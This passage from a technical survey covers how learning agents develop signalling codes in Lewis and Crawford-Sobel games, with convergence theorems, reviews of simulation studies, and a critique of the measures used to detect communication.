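The slopes above are exact averages, but real learners have to estimate them from individual rounds. In state A of the balanced Lewis game, sending X succeeds with probability 1/2 + *d* and sending Y with probability 1/2 − *d*. To detect this difference with reasonable confidence (twice its standard error), the speaker needs about 1/(2*d*²) trials of each message in that state. That is 50 trials when *d* is 0.1 and 5,000 when *d* is 0.01. If other events in the task double the standard deviation of the rewards, the speaker needs four times as many. A move that affects the reward directly has a larger effect at the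 start of learning.

Noise has the one benefit of pushing learners off saddle points. But the speaker takes time to collect thousands of trials, and the listener is learning meanwhile. If *d* changes from 0.01 to −0.01 halfway through, the speaker's evidence cancels out.

Learning too fast is also a problem. Suppose the speaker uses X for A while the listener takes X to mean B, so they always fail. If each immediately switches to the other's code, they still disagree and fail again, and this could repeat forever. Small steps prevent this because the agent with the weaker preference for its code switches first, and the two then agree.

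When the agents' interests are opposed, small steps no longer help. Suppose the listener still earns 1/2 + 2*ed* but the speaker earns 1/2 − 2*ed*, so the speaker earns more when the listener is wrong. The listener's slope is still 2*e*, but the speaker's is now −2*d*. When the speaker leans towards a code, the listener learns to follow it. The speaker then earns more by leaning towards the opposite code, and the listener follows again. The pair *e* and *d* circles around babbling without approaching it. Garrido-Merchán works through a game with the same structure and finds that steps of finite size increase the distance from the centre. With a step size of 0.1, it grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in fifty steps.

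Throughout this cycle, the messages nearly always carry some information about the state, yet both agents average only 1/2, the same as with babbling. Learning can therefore keep messages informative without benefiting either agent on average when the agents' interests conflict completely.

### Convergence theorems for Lewis games

The saddle-point argument describes behaviour near babbling and uses averages. For some learning rules, mathematicians have proved where whole runs end, noise included.

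*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analyses a simple learning rule. The speaker has an urn for each state, and the listener has one for each message. Every urn starts with one ball for each available choice, and the agents choose by drawing a ball at random. After a success, each agent returns its ball and adds another of the same colour. After a failure, each returns only the ball it drew. With two equally likely states, the success rate approaches 100% with probability 1, and the two perfect codes are equally likely to emerge.

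The proof uses a quantity calculated from past successes. It is the share in which A went with X times the share in which B went with Y, minus the corresponding product for the opposite code. This quantity is zero when the agents babble. Argiento and colleagues showed that its expected change always has the same sign as its current value, so learning drives the agents away from babbling at every point where the quantity is zero.

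The theorem doesn't guarantee that this happens quickly. Every success adds balls, so each new ball changes the probabilities less than the one before. Near babbling, a bias towards a code grows on average only in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas it grows exponentially for the gradient learner with its fixed step size.

Larger games have worse endings. Here is a code for three equally likely states and three messages:

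| State | Speaker sends | Listener chooses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X or Y | A | 100% |
| B | Z | B or C, equally often | 50% |
| C | Z | B or C, equally often | 50% |

The pair succeeds two-thirds of the time. Using Y for C would improve this, but both agents would have to change together. If only the speaker changes and sends Y in state C, the listener chooses A, and they fail every time in that state instead of half the time. If only the listener changes and answers Y with C, they fail whenever the speaker uses Y for A. This is the joint exploration problem again, in a code that already works fairly well.

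In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) extended the urn analysis to any number of states and messages. They proved that the expected reward rises on average and converges, and that the agents can end up with any of a large family of codes, each with positive probability. In these codes, a state may have several messages, or several states may share one, but a state with several messages shares none of them with another state. When there are as many messages as states, the success rate is the number of separate groups of linked states and messages divided by the number of states. The code in the table has two groups and three states.

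Population models have the same weakness. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, showed that replicator dynamics can get trapped in codes like these. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, independently found that partial communication emerges with positive probability in all but one special case. Hofbauer and Huttegger give a family of codes in which one state uses all the messages but one, and the other states share the remaining message. With ten states, such a code succeeds only 20% of the time, yet the dynamics still converge to it from some starting points.

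Agents can escape these traps by chance. In the table, the reward does not depend on how often the speaker uses Y rather than X for A, so the mixture can change at random. If the speaker stops using Y altogether, the listener loses nothing by answering Y with C, and the speaker can then use Y for C. Huttegger finds that random drift can destabilise partial communication but not a perfect code. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* reviews simulations in which populations got stuck less often when children made more errors in learning from their parents. A moderate amount of randomness therefore frees agents from partial codes, but the entropy calculation shows that too much prevents them from having any code.

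Whether agents get stuck also depends on the learning rule. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (Shearer, 2025), the speaker has an urn for each message instead of each state. It goes through the messages in a fixed order, draws a ball from each urn and sends the first message whose ball matches the state it has observed. If none matches, it stays silent. As balls for one state fill a message's urn, the speaker becomes less likely to use that message for other states. Shearer proved that this rule reaches a perfect code with probability 1 whenever there are as many messages as states, even if some states are much more common than others. However, learning is slow. In simulations with five states of unequal probability, 99.1% of runs had passed a success rate of 99.9% after ten million rounds.

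The theorems for the ordinary urn rule show that learning can end in a bad outcome, but simulations are needed to estimate how often this happens.

### A learning speaker and a fully informed listener

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, February 2026) analyses a learning speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model, where the speaker wants the number the listener chooses to exceed the state by *b*. The states are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and there are as many messages as states. The speaker uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every pair of state and message. After each round, it updates the estimate for the pair it just used, moving it part of the way towards the payoff received. The speaker favours messages with high estimates but occasionally sends one at random.

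The listener doesn't have to learn because it already knows the speaker's current policy, including how often the speaker experiments. It answers each message with the average of the states that could have produced it. Calvano and colleagues have in mind something like a rental platform that suggests prices to many hosts, who understand how it behaves but don't try to train it. They also prove that the results hold for a listener that learns, provided it learns much faster than the speaker.

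The first theorem shows that if the speaker's policy converges, it ends up close to an equilibrium, and that the gap shrinks as the remaining randomness decreases. Whether it converges, and near which equilibrium, depends on whether the agents' interests agree.

When the speaker and listener have the same interests (*b* = 0), babbling does not last. Suppose a babbling speaker's estimate of the payoff from some message in state 0.2 happens to rise slightly. The speaker then sends that message a little more often in state 0.2, so the listener's answer to it moves a little from 0.5 towards 0.2. This improves the speaker's payoff in that state, which raises the estimate again. In states near 1, the message now yields a lower payoff than the others, so the speaker uses it less there, and it becomes a clearer signal of a low state.

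This depends partly on the listener being able to choose any number. It can then respond slightly to a faint signal, which lets the speaker learn to strengthen that signal. In the game where state A occurs 90% of the time, a perfectly informed listener with only two actions would not respond to a faint signal.

Calvano and colleagues also worked out which equilibria the speaker can learn. The states that share a message must be next to one another, the middle state must have a message to itself, and neighbouring groups can differ in size by at most one state. On a grid of 21 states, the worst code that meets these conditions gives each of the three middle states its own message and puts the states on either side into groups of two, three and four. It still achieves 98% of the possible gain, where 0% is what the listener gets by always answering 0.5 and 100% is what it would get by knowing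 the state. The guaranteed share approaches 100% as the grid becomes finer.

In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the share ranged from 98.0% to 99.5%. Runs that started from a perfect code ended between 98.5% and 99.7%, so all of them lost some precision.

Exploration undermines the perfect code, in which the speaker reports every state exactly. Suppose the speaker uses this code but sends a random message 10% of the time. The listener compensates by moving its answers towards 0.5. In state 0.2, the accurate message gets the answer 0.23, while the message for 0.15 gets 0.185, which is closer to 0.2. The speaker therefore learns to exaggerate, the listener moves its answers further towards 0.5, and states near the two ends of the range merge into groups that share a message. The simulated speakers explored far less than 10% of the time by the end, but they had learned the grouped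 code during an early period of heavy exploration and kept it because it is also an equilibrium. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the randomness very slowly, the speaker nearly always found the perfect code.

### Conflict and codes that never settle

When interests conflict, the speaker's policy never settles. Calvano and colleagues proved that, for any *b* above half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 on the 21-state grid), the speaker has no chance of learning any equilibrium, including babbling.

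The reason is how the listener responds to unused messages. In equilibrium theory, the listener may treat an unexpected message like an expected one, but exploration rules this out. A message that the speaker sends only by accident is equally likely in every state, so a well-informed listener has to answer it with 0.5. For example, when *b* = 0.1, the listener answers 0.15 or 0.65 in the two-interval equilibrium from the previous section. In state 0.4, the speaker wants 0.5 but gets 0.65. It therefore learns to send an unused message, which the listener answers with 0.5, and the equilibrium breaks down. Equilibria in which the speaker spreads its choices over all the messages leave none unused, but these are unstable for much the same reason as babbling in the aligned case.

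In the simulations, the speaker keeps one or more stable groups of states at the top of the range. Below them, it reports the state almost exactly, but the message it uses for each state keeps changing. In each of these states, the speaker learns to use the message of a slightly higher state, because a higher answer from the listener earns it more reward. The lowest message gradually falls out of use until the listener answers it with about 0.5. The speaker then adopts it for states near the middle, and the process starts again. Calvano and colleagues compare this cycle to an escalator.

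The code keeps changing but remains useful because the listener always knows its current version. At the simulated levels of conflict, both agents averaged higher payoffs than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel, though the theorem itself shows only that no equilibrium lasts. Reducing the randomness slowly helped when the agents' interests agreed, but it eventually lowers the speaker's payoff when they conflict, so a designer who doesn't know which case applies can't simply choose the slowest schedule.

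These results only partly support Garrido-Merchán's claim, in a monograph dated November 2026, that an informative protocol that isn't an equilibrium "will not survive training, whatever the architecture". They support it for any one fixed code. The speaker on the escalator abandons every code it uses, because there is always some state in which another message earns a higher reward. But Garrido-Merchán also treats the equilibrium limit on the number of intervals as a limit on what trained agents can communicate. That doesn't follow, because agents can pass through a series of non-equilibrium codes and convey more on average than any equilibrium allows. Being an equilibrium isn't enough for a code to survive in this model either, since the speaker can't learn any of the equilibria.

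How widely the counterexample applies depends on how fast the listener learns. In ordinary joint training, the listener learns from reward at roughly the same speed as the speaker, so it would often respond to a code the speaker no longer uses. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that this lag would make communication less informative and might even cause the cycle to collapse into babbling. Their theorems don't cover two agents that learn at the same pace.

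## Simulations with simple learners in small games

Two agents that learn at the same pace are hard to analyse mathematically but easy to simulate. In a small game, each agent needs only a table with one number for each choice in each situation. When a run ends, a researcher can read both tables and check whether either agent could have done better.

### Two learners in Crawford and Sobel's game

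In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) simulated the game in which the speaker wants the listener's number to exceed the state by *b*. The state is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with equal probability. The speaker has six messages, and the listener chooses a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each player keeps a table of estimated rewards for its choices. The speaker's table has 36 entries, one for each pair of state and message, and the listener's has 66, one for each pair of message and number.

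After each round, both agents update only the entry they have just used:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

If the old estimate was −0.10 and the reward is −0.04, the new estimate is −0.094. The weight of a single reward fades quickly, to less than 1% of the estimate after 23 updates.

Learners pick choices with higher estimates more often, and a number called the temperature controls how much more often. It starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 0.0005% per round. If the speaker's estimates for two messages differ by 0.02, it picks the one with the higher estimate 55% of the time at the start and 92% of the time after 500,000 rounds. The temperature works like an entropy bonus that fades to zero, so exploration eventually ends.

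Condorelli and Furlan tried 101 values of *b*, from 0 to 0.5, with 1,000 runs for each. They stopped a run once both policies had hardly changed for 10,000 rounds in a row. Every run reached this point, typically in fewer than a million rounds.

At most values of *b*, the agents ended almost exactly at an equilibrium. The exceptions were near *b* = 0.1, where reporting every state exactly stops being an equilibrium, and near *b* = 0.3, where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best reply. For comparison, the listener's loss under babbling is about 0.117.

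The game has several equilibria, so it also matters which one the agents reach. The table shows the two most informative codes at each level of conflict, derived from the same boundary condition as in the continuous game. Each percentage is the share of the listener's uncertainty about the state that the message removes.

| Conflict parameter *b* | Most informative code | Second most informative code |
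|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | every state separate (100%) | depends on *b* |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2–0.4; 0.6–1 (56%) | 0–0.2; 0.4–1 (36%) |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0–0.2; 0.4–1 (36%) | 0; 0.2–1 (25%) |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2–1 (25%) | babbling (0%) |
| Above 0.3 | babbling (0%) | none |

Between 0.1 and 0.3, Condorelli and Furlan found that play reached either the most informative code or the second. As *b* rises, the agents tend to drop to the second code shortly before the first stops being an equilibrium. (Just below 0.3 the second code is babbling, so there the finding promises very little.)

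Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the drop happens when the speaker becomes nearly indifferent between the two equilibria. This is true of the speaker at the edge of a group, but it can't be true of the speaker's average payoff, because conflict subtracts the same amount, *b*², under every equilibrium. For example, one code separates state 0 from the rest, and the listener answers with 0 or 0.6. In state 0 with *b* = 0.21, the speaker loses 0.044 by being honest and 0.152 by exaggerating. With *b* = 0.29, the losses are 0.084 and 0.096, and a little randomness in the listener's replies could hide the difference.

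When *b* is below 0.1, the agents could report every state exactly, but they do so only when *b* is almost zero. By about 0.05, they use only the three-group code, which conveys 56% of the information. Condorelli and Furlan conclude that communication reaches the level of the most informative equilibrium, but this overstates how much the agents communicate when conflict is mild.

Some of this shortfall comes from ending exploration too soon. Condorelli and Furlan varied how fast the temperature falls, so runs lasted from about 200,000 to 3.2 million rounds. When it fell more slowly, more runs ended at an equilibrium, and the codes came closer to the most informative one.

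The number of messages mattered less. With nine messages instead of six, the agents learned more slowly but communicated about as well. With only three, they tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium possible with three messages. The agents' behaviour was noisier with nine states because their tables were larger and each entry got fewer updates before exploration ended.

One variation produced an outcome that cannot occur in equilibrium. When low states were more common than high ones, the speaker did better than under babbling, but the listener ended with a lower payoff than it would have had from ignoring the messages, which means it had not finished learning. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation. They suspect that the listener sometimes had several equally good replies, but choosing among those would not lower its payoff.

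### Why two learners settle and a single learner cycles

These results seem to contradict the theorem of Calvano and colleagues, under which the speaker never settles near an equilibrium. On a six-state grid, the theorem applies to every *b* above 0.1, but Condorelli and Furlan's agents nearly always settled near an equilibrium at those values.

A fully informed listener answers unused messages with 0.5, which gives the speaker a reason to abandon an equilibrium code. Condorelli and Furlan's listener instead has to learn each response from its own rewards. Once the speaker has almost stopped sending a message, the listener has no new experience with it, and its response stays where it was. In their runs with spare messages, the listener's final responses to those messages gave the speaker no reason to send them.

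The studies also differ in whether exploration ends. The speaker simulated by Calvano and colleagues kept sending a random message about once in every thousand rounds, so it went on discovering better messages. Condorelli and Furlan's agents eventually stop experimenting, and little then causes their policies to change. To that extent, the design guarantees that play settles, but not that it settles at an equilibrium, so the finding that it reaches an equilibrium is more informative.

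When interests conflict, slower decay also affects the two cases differently, bringing two learners closer to the best equilibrium but eventually harming a speaker that faces a fully informed listener. The studies differ both in who learns and in whether exploration ends, so they can't show which difference matters more. Simulating two equally fast learners that never stop exploring would help to separate the effects of the two differences.

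The runs support only part of Calvano and colleagues' conjecture that a slow listener would harm communication. Condorelli and Furlan's agents learn equally fast. They convey less than the cycling speaker, but they don't end up babbling as long as the conflict is moderate.

### Cooperation that depends on forgetting

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the speaker only reports a fact. Alexander (2014), in *Cheap Talk, Reinforcement Learning and the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied agents that both signal and act. The agents are nodes in a network, and each pair of neighbours plays a prisoner's dilemma every round. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 2. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 1.

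Before acting, the two neighbours send each other signals. Each agent draws its signal from an urn that starts with a single black ball. If it draws the black ball, it invents a new signal. It has another urn for each signal it has received, and each of these starts with one ball for cooperating and one for defecting. The agent draws its action from the urn for its partner's signal. After the encounter, it adds balls equal in number to its payoff, both for the signal it sent and for the action it took.

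Signals made essentially no difference in this version. In 100 simulations of five agents in a ring, cooperation had fallen to about 5% after 10,000 rounds. Beggs had already proved that learners of this type eventually stop choosing an action if its payoff is always lower than another's. This explains the result, because a signal only determines which urn an agent updates, and defecting has the higher payoff for every urn.

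Alexander then made the agents discount the past by shrinking every weight in an urn (the equivalent of a number of balls), except the black ball's, by 5% at the start of each round. Agents discarded a signal once its weight fell below 0.01, but they never discarded an action. They again moved quickly to defection but later learned to cooperate. Alexander found this pattern in 1,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds on each of four networks: a ring of six agents, a star of ten, a tree of thirteen and a four-by-four grid. The shape of the network affected how quickly cooperation spread. Agents that discounted the past but had no signals soon defected, so cooperation required both discounting and signals.

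Discounting matters partly because it keeps agents inventing signals. Alexander's explanation uses payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 per round has a signal weight of about 1,000 after 1,000 rounds, so it hardly ever draws the black ball and invents a new signal. With discounting, that weight can't exceed 20, because 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … equals 20, so an agent with one neighbour still invents a signal about once in 21 rounds. Each new signal gives the partner a fresh urn, in which cooperating and defecting are equally likely. If both agents happen to cooperate a few times, their signals can build up a weight of 40, twice the weight of signals that lead to mutual defection.

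Forgetting also makes rarely used urns easier to change. Suppose the weights are 10 for defecting and 1 for cooperating, so the agent cooperates 9% of the time. A single reward of 2 for cooperating raises this to 23%. After 50 rounds without use, the weights have shrunk to 0.77 and 0.077. The chance of cooperating is still 9%, but the same reward now raises it to 73%.

The model gives little reason to think that an agent's signal honestly indicates what it will do. An agent's action depends on the signal it receives, not the one it sends, so the signal works more as a cue for the partner than as a promise. Signals and actions could become correlated as neighbours develop the same habits, but Alexander reports only how often agents cooperate, not how well their signals predict their actions.

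The incentive to exploit a cooperative partner hasn't changed either. Cooperation survives mostly because agents stop trying defection. After 100 consecutive rounds of rewarded cooperation in response to one signal, a starting weight of 1 for defecting has shrunk to 0.006, while the weight for cooperating is close to 40. The agent would then defect about once in 7,000 rounds. An agent that kept testing both actions would notice that defecting earns a higher reward. Alexander's result therefore doesn't contradict the equilibrium analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, and it may not hold for learners with better memories.

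### When messages have a price

In practice, sending and reading messages can take time or energy. Such messages are not cheap talk in the strict sense, but studying them shows what happens when agents spend time or energy on signalling in the early phase, when it is still useless.

In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes, Kiszlinger and Szita let a speaker and a listener choose whether to use a channel. Using it lowers each agent's reward. The listener guesses which of two states the speaker is in, and both earn 1 for a correct guess and lose 1 for a wrong one. Each agent starts out using the channel 75% of the time, with only a slight random preference for a code.

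At the start, a message adds at most 0.04 to the average reward if the listener hears it. The listener hears only three-quarters of messages, so sending one adds at most 0.03 on average. If the penalty for speaking is larger than that, the speaker immediately does better by saying less, and the listener has the same reason to stop listening. The agents can therefore abandon the channel before they develop a code. In 1,000 runs per setting, most of them with small gradient-trained policies rather than value tables, the agents succeeded less often as the penalty rose.

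The researchers conclude that agents need to model each other's goals, and agents with such models often succeeded at high cost. But when both agents tried to anticipate the other's reaction, each wrongly assumed the other was not doing the same, and they agreed on a code in only about half the runs. The researchers also note that communication can develop without such a model if one agent has a fixed policy. The difficulty therefore comes from both agents learning at once, and the word "necessary" in the title is too strong.

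Bhuckory and Krishnamachari (2024), in *The Signaler-Responder Game*, used a different kind of learner, one that knows the game's payoffs and learns only probabilities, such as how often the other agent will respond. The speaker sometimes needs help, and it can signal always, never, only when it needs help or only when it doesn't. The listener can respond or ignore the signal. Both agents receive 1 when a response meets a need, but the listener loses 0.8 each time it responds. The agents use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a plausible value from its current beliefs and chooses the best strategy for that value.

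When each signal carried a penalty of 0.5 and the speaker needed help 80% of the time, the speaker learned to signal only when it needed help, and the listener learned to respond. When signalling and responding each carried a penalty of 2, the speaker stopped signalling and the listener stopped responding.

The result was less obvious when signalling carried no penalty. False alarms no longer reduced the speaker's reward, so it split its choices equally between always signalling and signalling only when it needed help. If it needs help 80% of the time, a signal still reflects a real need 89% of the time, which is enough to justify a response. If it needs help only 10% of the time, that figure falls to 18%, and the listener learned to ignore the signals. Both agents would have received higher rewards if the speaker had signalled only real needs and the listener had responded, which is also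 an equilibrium. Bhuckory and Krishnamachari's general conclusion that their agents find efficient equilibria therefore does not hold here. Even a small penalty for signalling would have given the speaker a reason not to raise false alarms.

Forgetting was useful in this game too. When Bhuckory and Krishnamachari changed the payoffs after 10,000 rounds, the agents adapted slowly because they had to unlearn strong beliefs. Resetting the beliefs made them adapt much faster, although this required the simulation to notify them of the change.

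### Coordination without a shared code

Even perfect coordination doesn't show that two agents use signals in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had agents in separate environments play a Lewis game. The speaker sees one of two states but not the listener's action, and the listener acts without seeing the state. They share only the signal and the reward. Neither knows in advance which action is right in which state, and they take turns as speaker and listener.

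After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward in essentially all 1,000 runs. But in about half of all rounds, the speaker would have responded to its own signal with the opposite action. This happened in nearly every round of about 40% of the runs, and almost never in another 40%.

Two agents can develop a different code for each direction of communication because each agent keeps separate records for speaking and for listening. Suppose Ann says X for red and Ben has learned the right response. When Ben speaks, he may say Y for red, and Ann can learn the right response to that. The reward does not favor matching codes, so with two possible codes for each direction, they match by chance half the time.

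The mismatch becomes harmful when a third agent joins. The newcomer keeps a single record for each signal, so it can't interpret X correctly from both Ann, who uses it for red, and Ben, who uses it for green. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was only 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Groups of three that all interacted from the beginning avoided this problem. They earned 0.99, and the listener did what the speaker would have done in 98% of rounds. Each agent had to understand the other two, which pushed those two towards the same way of speaking. A fourth agent could then join without lasting harm. Kondylidis and colleagues also divided four agents into two groups and allowed communication only between the groups. Each group could then develop its own code, and the average reward was 0.68 after the researchers lifted the restriction, so the number of agents alone was not enough.

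### What small games leave out

In all of these games, a response and a reward follow each message within one short encounter, so the simulations provide little evidence about credit assignment in longer tasks.

Tables also quickly become impractical. Condorelli and Furlan's two agents had only 102 entries between them and still needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. In the grid task of Hill and colleagues, two agents and two goals can be arranged on 36 cells in more than 800,000 ways, and in each arrangement an agent has ten combinations of move and bit to choose from. An agent could not try every combination in every arrangement often enough to estimate each value separately.

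A neural network avoids this by generalising from situations it has seen to similar ones. But an update for one situation then changes behaviour in others. Correcting a speaker's message for one state may also change its messages for other states, which does not happen with a table. If the message policy and the action policy share part of the network, learning to move can change the messages the agent sends.

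In most of these games, the speaker also has nothing to do except signal, so the games can't show whether a code for intentions would develop in competition with fixed habits.

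## Experiments in which messages matched actions but nobody used them

Lowe and colleagues trained neural-network agents that had to signal and act in the same round. The messages predicted the speakers' next actions fairly well, as they would if they encoded intentions. But the agents earned just as much reward when random symbols replaced every message, and the listeners hardly reacted to the messages they received.

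### Games in which agents talk and then act

The agents play matrix games, in which each agent has its own table of rewards for every combination of actions. The agents' interests overlap only partly. Both see both tables but remember nothing from earlier rounds. Each agent has 2, 4 or 8 actions and can send one of 4, 6 or 10 symbols. A random draw decides which agent sends the first symbol. The other agent sees it and sends one back, and then both act at the same time.

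Each agent is a single network. Two shared layers process the tables and any messages. The last shared layer feeds three separate outputs, which give the probability of each action, the probability of each message and an estimate of the coming reward.

The training method is REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

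−(*r* − *V*) ln *π*(*a*) − 0.1(*r* − *V*) ln *π*(*m*) + 0.1(*r* − *V*)² − 0.01*H*

Here *r* is the reward, *V* is the network's estimate of it, and *π*(*a*) and *π*(*m*) are the probabilities of the action and message that the agent chose. For the message, *V* uses only what the agent knew when sending it. The first two terms train the action policy and the message policy, and the third improves the estimate. The last term is a bonus for the entropy *H* of the two policies. All four terms also change the shared layers.

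Lowe and colleagues first kept the same payoff tables for a whole run, and the agents did not learn to communicate in any game. In a prisoner's dilemma that paid each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, they averaged 1.001, so they nearly always defected. In another game, two agents want to spend the evening together, but one earns 2 at the opera and 1 at a fight, and the other earns the reverse. They averaged 1.5, so they always met, and the spread between runs is consistent with each agent getting its favourite evening in half of the ten runs. In both games speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, was zero because the agents had settled into fixed actions, which left no uncertainty for messages to reduce. When the agents' interests were completely opposed, they cycled through their actions but still did not communicate.

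### Messages that predicted actions

To make actions harder to predict, Lowe and colleagues then generated new tables for every round, drawing each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. The messages now predicted actions, with a speaker consistency of 0.202 out of a maximum of ln 2, or 0.693, for two actions. If the code was symmetrical, someone who saw only the message could guess the speaker's action correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% without it. Inspection of the policies also showed that one of the two agents clearly signalled its next move.

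Three further training conditions tested where this link came from. The table gives speaker consistency in each.

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols replace all messages before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Reward does not train the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

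In the most informative test, each agent still chose a symbol, but its partner received a random one throughout training. The chosen symbols could not affect any reward, so reward could not have taught the speakers to signal, yet speaker consistency stayed about the same.

The rewards are also evidence that the agents didn't use the messages. In the three sizes of game, the agents averaged 1.43, 1.63 and 1.12 with real messages, and 1.42, 1.60 and 1.13 with scrambled ones. These differences are well within the margin of error.

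Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern in agents that remembered the previous five rounds and learned with a different algorithm. In 2×2 games, for example, speaker consistency was 0.169 with real messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks.

### How shared layers produce a false signal

To choose good actions, the network must separate tables that call for different actions by the last shared layer, because the action output can only draw straight boundaries through the values it receives. The message output receives the same values, so almost any way of turning them into messages will reflect the coming action to some extent.

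This effect can be strong even when the message output is untrained. Suppose one unit in the last shared layer has the value 2 when the agent is about to go left and −2 when it is about to go right. The untrained message output has random weights, say 0.5 for symbol X and −0.3 for symbol Y. Before a left move, X scores 1.0 and Y scores −0.6, so softmax gives X a probability of 83%. Before a right move, the signs reverse and Y gets 83%. If both moves are equally common, speaker consistency is 0.24, slightly more than the trained agents reached in 2×2 games.

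Lowe and colleagues checked this explanation by plotting the last layer's values for 100 random 2×2 games. The games formed groups according to the agent's action when the network was shared, but not when messages had a separate network.

They also conclude that speaker consistency disappears with separate networks. This slightly overstates the result for the 4×4 games, where about a quarter of it remained. (Random messages scored 0.008 there, because a finite sample always contains some accidental correlation.) The remainder could be real signalling, or it could arise because both networks receive the same tables. Testing separate networks with scrambled messages would help distinguish these explanations, since only real signalling depends on the other agent receiving the original message.

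Shared layers are common in reinforcement learning, so the same misleading correlation between messages and actions could appear in other studies. Lowe and colleagues expect this to happen occasionally. The agents that Hill and colleagues trained on the grid task also use one policy network to choose both their move and their bit, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that the agents had learned to signal their intentions.

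### Why the listeners ignored the messages

A message can predict the speaker's action without telling the listener anything new. Speaker consistency is an average over all tables, but the listener sees the particular tables of each game. Suppose left is clearly best for the speaker in half of the games and right in the other half, and the speaker sends X before every left move and Y before every right move. Speaker consistency is then at its maximum, but a listener that can see the speaker's table already knows which move the speaker will make, so X and Y add nothing. The relevant measure for the listener is how much the message reveals about the action among games with the same tables, which is zero here.

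Lowe and colleagues tested this by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict an agent's action from its partner's inputs. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy.

The structure of random 2×2 games suggests that the agents had little useful to tell each other. Three-quarters of these games have exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium, which both agents could in principle work out from the payoff tables. One in eight has none, and there an agent may do better by hiding its plans. Only the remaining eighth have two, so an announcement could settle which one to play.

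This can't be the whole explanation, and the joint exploration problem probably contributed. As random games get larger, the share with several equilibria rises towards about a quarter, so announcements should become more useful. Yet the listeners reacted even less in the 4×4 and 8×8 games than in the 2×2 games.

The same accident might help in a task where listeners cannot see the speaker's table. Speakers usually send noise at the start of training, but shared layers would make their messages carry some information about their actions, which listeners could learn from. Lowe and colleagues did not test this, so their experiment is better evidence about how to measure communication than about whether agents can learn to announce intentions.

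### What three common measures detect

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues introduced speaker consistency in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in a version scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The unscaled version that Lowe and colleagues use is

Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) ln [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))]

where *p*(*a*, *m*) is the share of rounds in which the speaker sends message *m* and then takes action *a*, and the sum covers every combination of message and action.

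*Instantaneous coordination*, from the same paper by Jaques and colleagues, uses this formula with the listener's next action in place of the speaker's. Both measures require only a record of what the agents did.

*Causal influence of communication* requires an intervention. The researcher takes one game, holds everything the listener observes fixed except the message, inserts each possible message in turn and reads off the listener's action probabilities. The influence in that game is

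Σ *p*(*m*) *p*(*a* | *m*) ln [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)]

where *p*(*a* | *m*) is the probability of the listener's action *a* after message *m*, and *p*(*a*) is its average over the messages. Averaging over many games gives the final score.

The next table applies the three measures to invented cases with two equally common messages and two actions. Every score is either 0 or the maximum, 0.69. The influence scores weight both messages equally.

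| Case | Speaker consistency | Instantaneous coordination | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light that both agents can see determines the message and both actions | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The speaker truthfully announces its action. The listener should copy it in half of the games and do the opposite in the rest, and does so | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The speaker reports a private fact that has nothing to do with its own action, and the listener acts on it | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
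| The speaker sends the result of a coin toss, and the listener copies it | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the case with the light, the listener ignores the message, but both measures based on records are at their maximum. Lowe and colleagues treat instantaneous coordination as sufficient evidence of listening, but that inference is valid only if nothing else influences both the message and the listener's action.

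They themselves describe the case with truthful announcements as a reason to distrust a low score. Averaged across games, the listener takes each action half the time after either message, so its careful responses cancel out. Influence avoids this problem because it compares messages within a single game.

None of the measures can distinguish the private fact from the coin toss. A researcher would also have to check whether messages depend on what the speaker observes, for example by changing the observation and seeing whether the message changes.

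Even large differences in behaviour can produce a low instantaneous coordination score. In Hill and colleagues' grid task, one agent was about three times as likely to move up after a 0 as after a 1. Assuming 0 and 1 were equally common, the agent's full set of action probabilities gives a score of only about 0.017, or 2.5% of the maximum for a one-bit message.

The causal influence measure also has weaknesses. In the published procedure, *p*(*m*) is the speaker's own probability of sending *m* in that game. A speaker with a perfectly clear code sends one message with certainty, so there are no other messages to compare it with and the score is zero, however closely the listener follows it. Giving all messages equal weight solves this, but it includes messages that the speaker would never send in that situation.

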